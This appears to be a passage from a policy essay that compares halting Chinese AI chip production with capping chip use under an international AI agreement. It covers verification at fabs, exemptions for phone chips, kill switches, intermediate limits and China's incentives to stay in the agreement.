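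A complete halt is much easier to verify than a quota. Under a halt on Ascend production at SMIC, one newly made die proves a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a quota have to know SMIC's true yield. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to detect tampering in chipmaking, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends neutral outside verifiers. The survey doesn't cover counting chips, but inspectors enforcing a quota would face the same secrecy about how a fab works.

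However, counting new chips can't replace monitoring the old ones. China could use its existing accelerators to exceed every proposed limit on training runs, including the loosest, 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a production cap without any monitoring of use, China could do this without leaving the agreement. The practical choice is therefore between a use cap alone and a use cap combined with limits on production.

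### Phones and cars

Opponents of a halt point out that the same factories make other products. They do make phone chips, but a halt at 7nm would barely affect car chips, which mostly come from older lines.

The online supplement argues that AI chips differ clearly from phone chips, so inspectors could let a production line shared by both keep running and check that it makes no AI chips. Scher and colleagues would recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The HBM test could miss the Ascend 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's output in 2026 and probably uses a different kind of memory, so inspectors would do better to examine the logic die.

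Phone chips would not themselves form a large reserve. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that combining hundreds of small chips to replace one H100 works badly because of delays and limited memory. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

But a halt that protects phone buyers by allowing phone production also preserves the lines, so it can't remove most of the production capacity. There is still a strong case for allowing phone production if negotiators mainly want time, since the lines would need eight months to deliver their first accelerators.

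### Self-sufficiency

A halt would require China to stop building an industry it regards as a matter of national security. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts 295 billion plan to build a national AI data center* reports that China's planning commission is drafting plans for a network that China Mobile and China Telecom would link into a single grid by 2028, using at least 80% domestic technology. Including upgrades to the electricity grid, the cost could exceed 5 trillion yuan, or roughly $700 billion. A production cap would leave this network without most of its planned chips.

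The United States gets most of its AI chips from TSMC in Taiwan and could order from there again if the agreement collapsed. China could not, because export controls would probably stay in place or become tighter. A halt that applied equally to both countries would therefore leave China more exposed afterwards.

The United States would give up far more computing power than China, though. A production halt in 2026 would have stopped about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Chinese production and more than 23 million of Nvidia's. Because a halt would also keep China from falling further behind, a government that cared mostly about the gap might prefer it to a use cap, under which American companies would add twenty times as many chips as China each year.

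Negotiators could also compensate China for its restraint. Scher and Thiergart imagine a scenario in which China threatens war over an American breakthrough and an agreement follows. Inspectors then monitor mostly American data centres, because China has few chips, and China might get access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario assumes that the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. The more chips China made, the less reason the United States would have to accept such one-sided monitoring.

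The most relevant compensation to China for halting chip production would be a guaranteed supply of foreign chips in monitored sites. This would replace the lost computing power but not the independence from foreign suppliers that the domestic industry is meant to provide.

### The reward for building fabs

Under a use cap, a new fab supplies chips for permitted work while the agreement lasts and adds to the reserve available if the agreement fails. Each government can see the other building fabs and has reason to build more of its own. In Gan's model, the growing stock also shortens the time a follower needs to catch up, even though both sides comply.

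This argument assumes that the agreement would affect how many fabs China builds, but China would build many anyway to replace imports and meet demand. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* adds that policies for building fabs affect the next decade, not the years before 2028. The reward for building fabs is therefore a weak objection to a two-year pause but a serious one to a cap meant to last ten years.

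Scher and colleagues treat the right to make chips as an advantage because it gives countries a reason to join. Non-members could not buy chips or chipmaking equipment from members. This incentive is weaker for China than for a country without fabs, and will weaken further as China learns to make its own tools. A rule against new 7nm-class lines could remove much of the reward for joining without closing any existing plant.

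### Switching the chips off

Supporters of use caps reply that the chip stockpile is safe because other states could disable it. Those states would have to know where the chips were, have a way to stop them, and act before China had finished using them.

The draft by Scher and colleagues deals well with location. Members would have 120 days to gather all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, and inspectors might, for instance, need to be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an international airport. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a government could not report chips as broken and keep them.

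Limiting chip use is harder than limiting production. *5 Plan A scenarios* suggests building monitoring and a remote kill switch into each chip, and enforcing this at the few fabs that make them. For Ascends, this would mean supervising both Huawei's design and SMIC's production. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years. But the two-to-five-year estimate is for mechanisms that are secure against a state that fears the consequences of being caught, and China would no longer have that fear in an open breakout.

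Plan A relies on the threat of destruction instead. It would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's. This would largely solve the problem of seizure, because China could not simply take over a building in Canada.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with interests of their own. Friedman also expects vulnerable data centres to make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that feared losing them would be tempted to strike first or to use them while it could. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, depends on weapons that survive a first strike.

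If the chips stayed in China and had no reliable locks, the only way to disable them would be to attack Chinese territory. The United States might threaten to do so over a project it considered an immediate danger to human survival. A threat over a breach of a training limit would be much less believable, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could finish within weeks. An estimate of the reserve therefore should not treat monitored chips as disabled.

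### Middle forms

Several designs fall between unrestricted chip production and a complete halt. They limit different parts of the reserve, so they can be combined.

*A replacement quota* would hold the stock of chips constant, much as Scher and colleagues' optional annual limit would. In the five-year example, China would replace the 200,000 H100-equivalents that failed each year, which would take about 1,650 logic wafers a month, or 8% of national output by Nikkei's figure. China would have 2 million H100-equivalents on the day of the collapse instead of 5.7 million. But its engineers would stay in practice and a few AI wafers would already be in progress, so new production would start sooner than after a halt. This seems the best compromise for a long agreement, provided inspectors can measure yields.

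*A limit on HBM alone* would not affect phones, would require access to only a few companies, and would restrict the part that China finds hardest to make. But it would push Huawei towards chips like the 950PR, so it would slow running models more than pretraining them. An HBM limit would therefore suit an agreement more concerned about large numbers of AI agents than about a single training run.

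*A limit on tools* would restrain growth in China's chipmaking capacity but leave its existing capacity in place. The lithography machines that China already has could print several times as many 7nm-class wafers as it now makes, so a freeze on new machines would hardly reduce output in the first two years after a cap collapsed. The freeze would do more to counter the slow erosion of a cap over a decade.

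Allied governments could enforce part of a limit on chipmaking tools without China's consent, and the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that Washington has not fully used this leverage. The leverage will shrink as China replaces imported tools, so a lasting limit would also have to cover Chinese toolmakers and put inspectors in their workshops.

*Equal ceilings* on the chips each country may hold would affect China and the United States very differently. At 5 million H100-equivalents each, China could more than double its stock of domestic chips, while American companies would have to give up most of theirs. Ceilings proportional to current holdings would avoid this but would make the American lead permanent. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for cutting below existing levels.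 The treaty is also a warning about unequal limits, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States and left the treaty system in the 1930s.

*A cap on unmonitored stock*, such as the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, helps against secret cheating. It does not limit the monitored stock, which would be nearly all of the reserve in an open breakout.

Inspectors at SMIC and CXMT would give earlier warning of a breakout because they would see production lines switch from phone chips to Ascend AI chips. They would not make the reserve smaller. The agreement should state in advance what share of wafers could go to AI chips.

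Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet medium-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites. Inspectors at the gates could weigh or X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would work poorly at a fab, because a box of 25 wafers fits in the boot of a car. Inspectors would have to work inside the fab, where SMIC has secrets to protect.

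They should report to the national government as well as to the fab's owner, because cities own several of the Huawei-linked plants and want them to grow. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported pollution to protect their industries until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

### Reasons to stay in the agreement

Friedman's main objection applies to every design. Monitoring can detect violations, but it can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Better inspections also don't help if the two sides can't agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by offering it time to catch up and access to algorithms, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the agreement protected the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment.

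The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that nuclear arms control offers AI a good model for thresholds and crisis channels, but that its enforcement leverage doesn't carry over, because nuclear programmes need rare materials and visible facilities, while data, algorithms and talent are spread around the world. This is convincing for finished models, which a state can copy and hide, but less so for fabs, which are about as visible as enrichment plants. Limits on chip production would therefore preserve more of that leverage than limits on models would.

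Friedman reports that Plan A gives its proposed agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 28% over the first five years. Negotiators should therefore plan for what each side would hold on the day the agreement failed.

The choice of cap also affects the incentive to leave the agreement. Under a use cap, China's reward for leaving grows every year with its stock of chips. But the American stock grows faster, so China would also face a stronger rival if it left, which might persuade it to stay. Under a production cap, neither stock grows. That gives both governments a reason to stay if they mainly fear a sudden advance by the other, but it won't deter a government that believes it could restart its factories first.

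Little is known about which limits China's leaders would accept. Alexander argues that they share American fears about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement replied that this confuses the interests of the country with those of Xi Jinping and the party elite, who might lose power in a much richer and more open China. Someone responded in the same thread that losing the race would be even more dangerous for them, and that they so far seem to see AI only as an important economic and military technology.

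Friedman writes that China's stated policy supports international cooperation on AI safety but insists on sovereignty, the right to development and domestic technology. Friedman thinks China's leadership could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI in a system that foreigners inspect.

China might accept some inspection, since the IAEA already inspects some of its civil nuclear plants, though those inspections don't require it to give up an industry. This indirect evidence suggests that China would probably accept a use cap with some access to its fabs more readily than a production halt, and a halt more readily than the removal of its chipmaking tools. However, removing the tools would shrink the reserve the most, and a use cap would shrink it the least.
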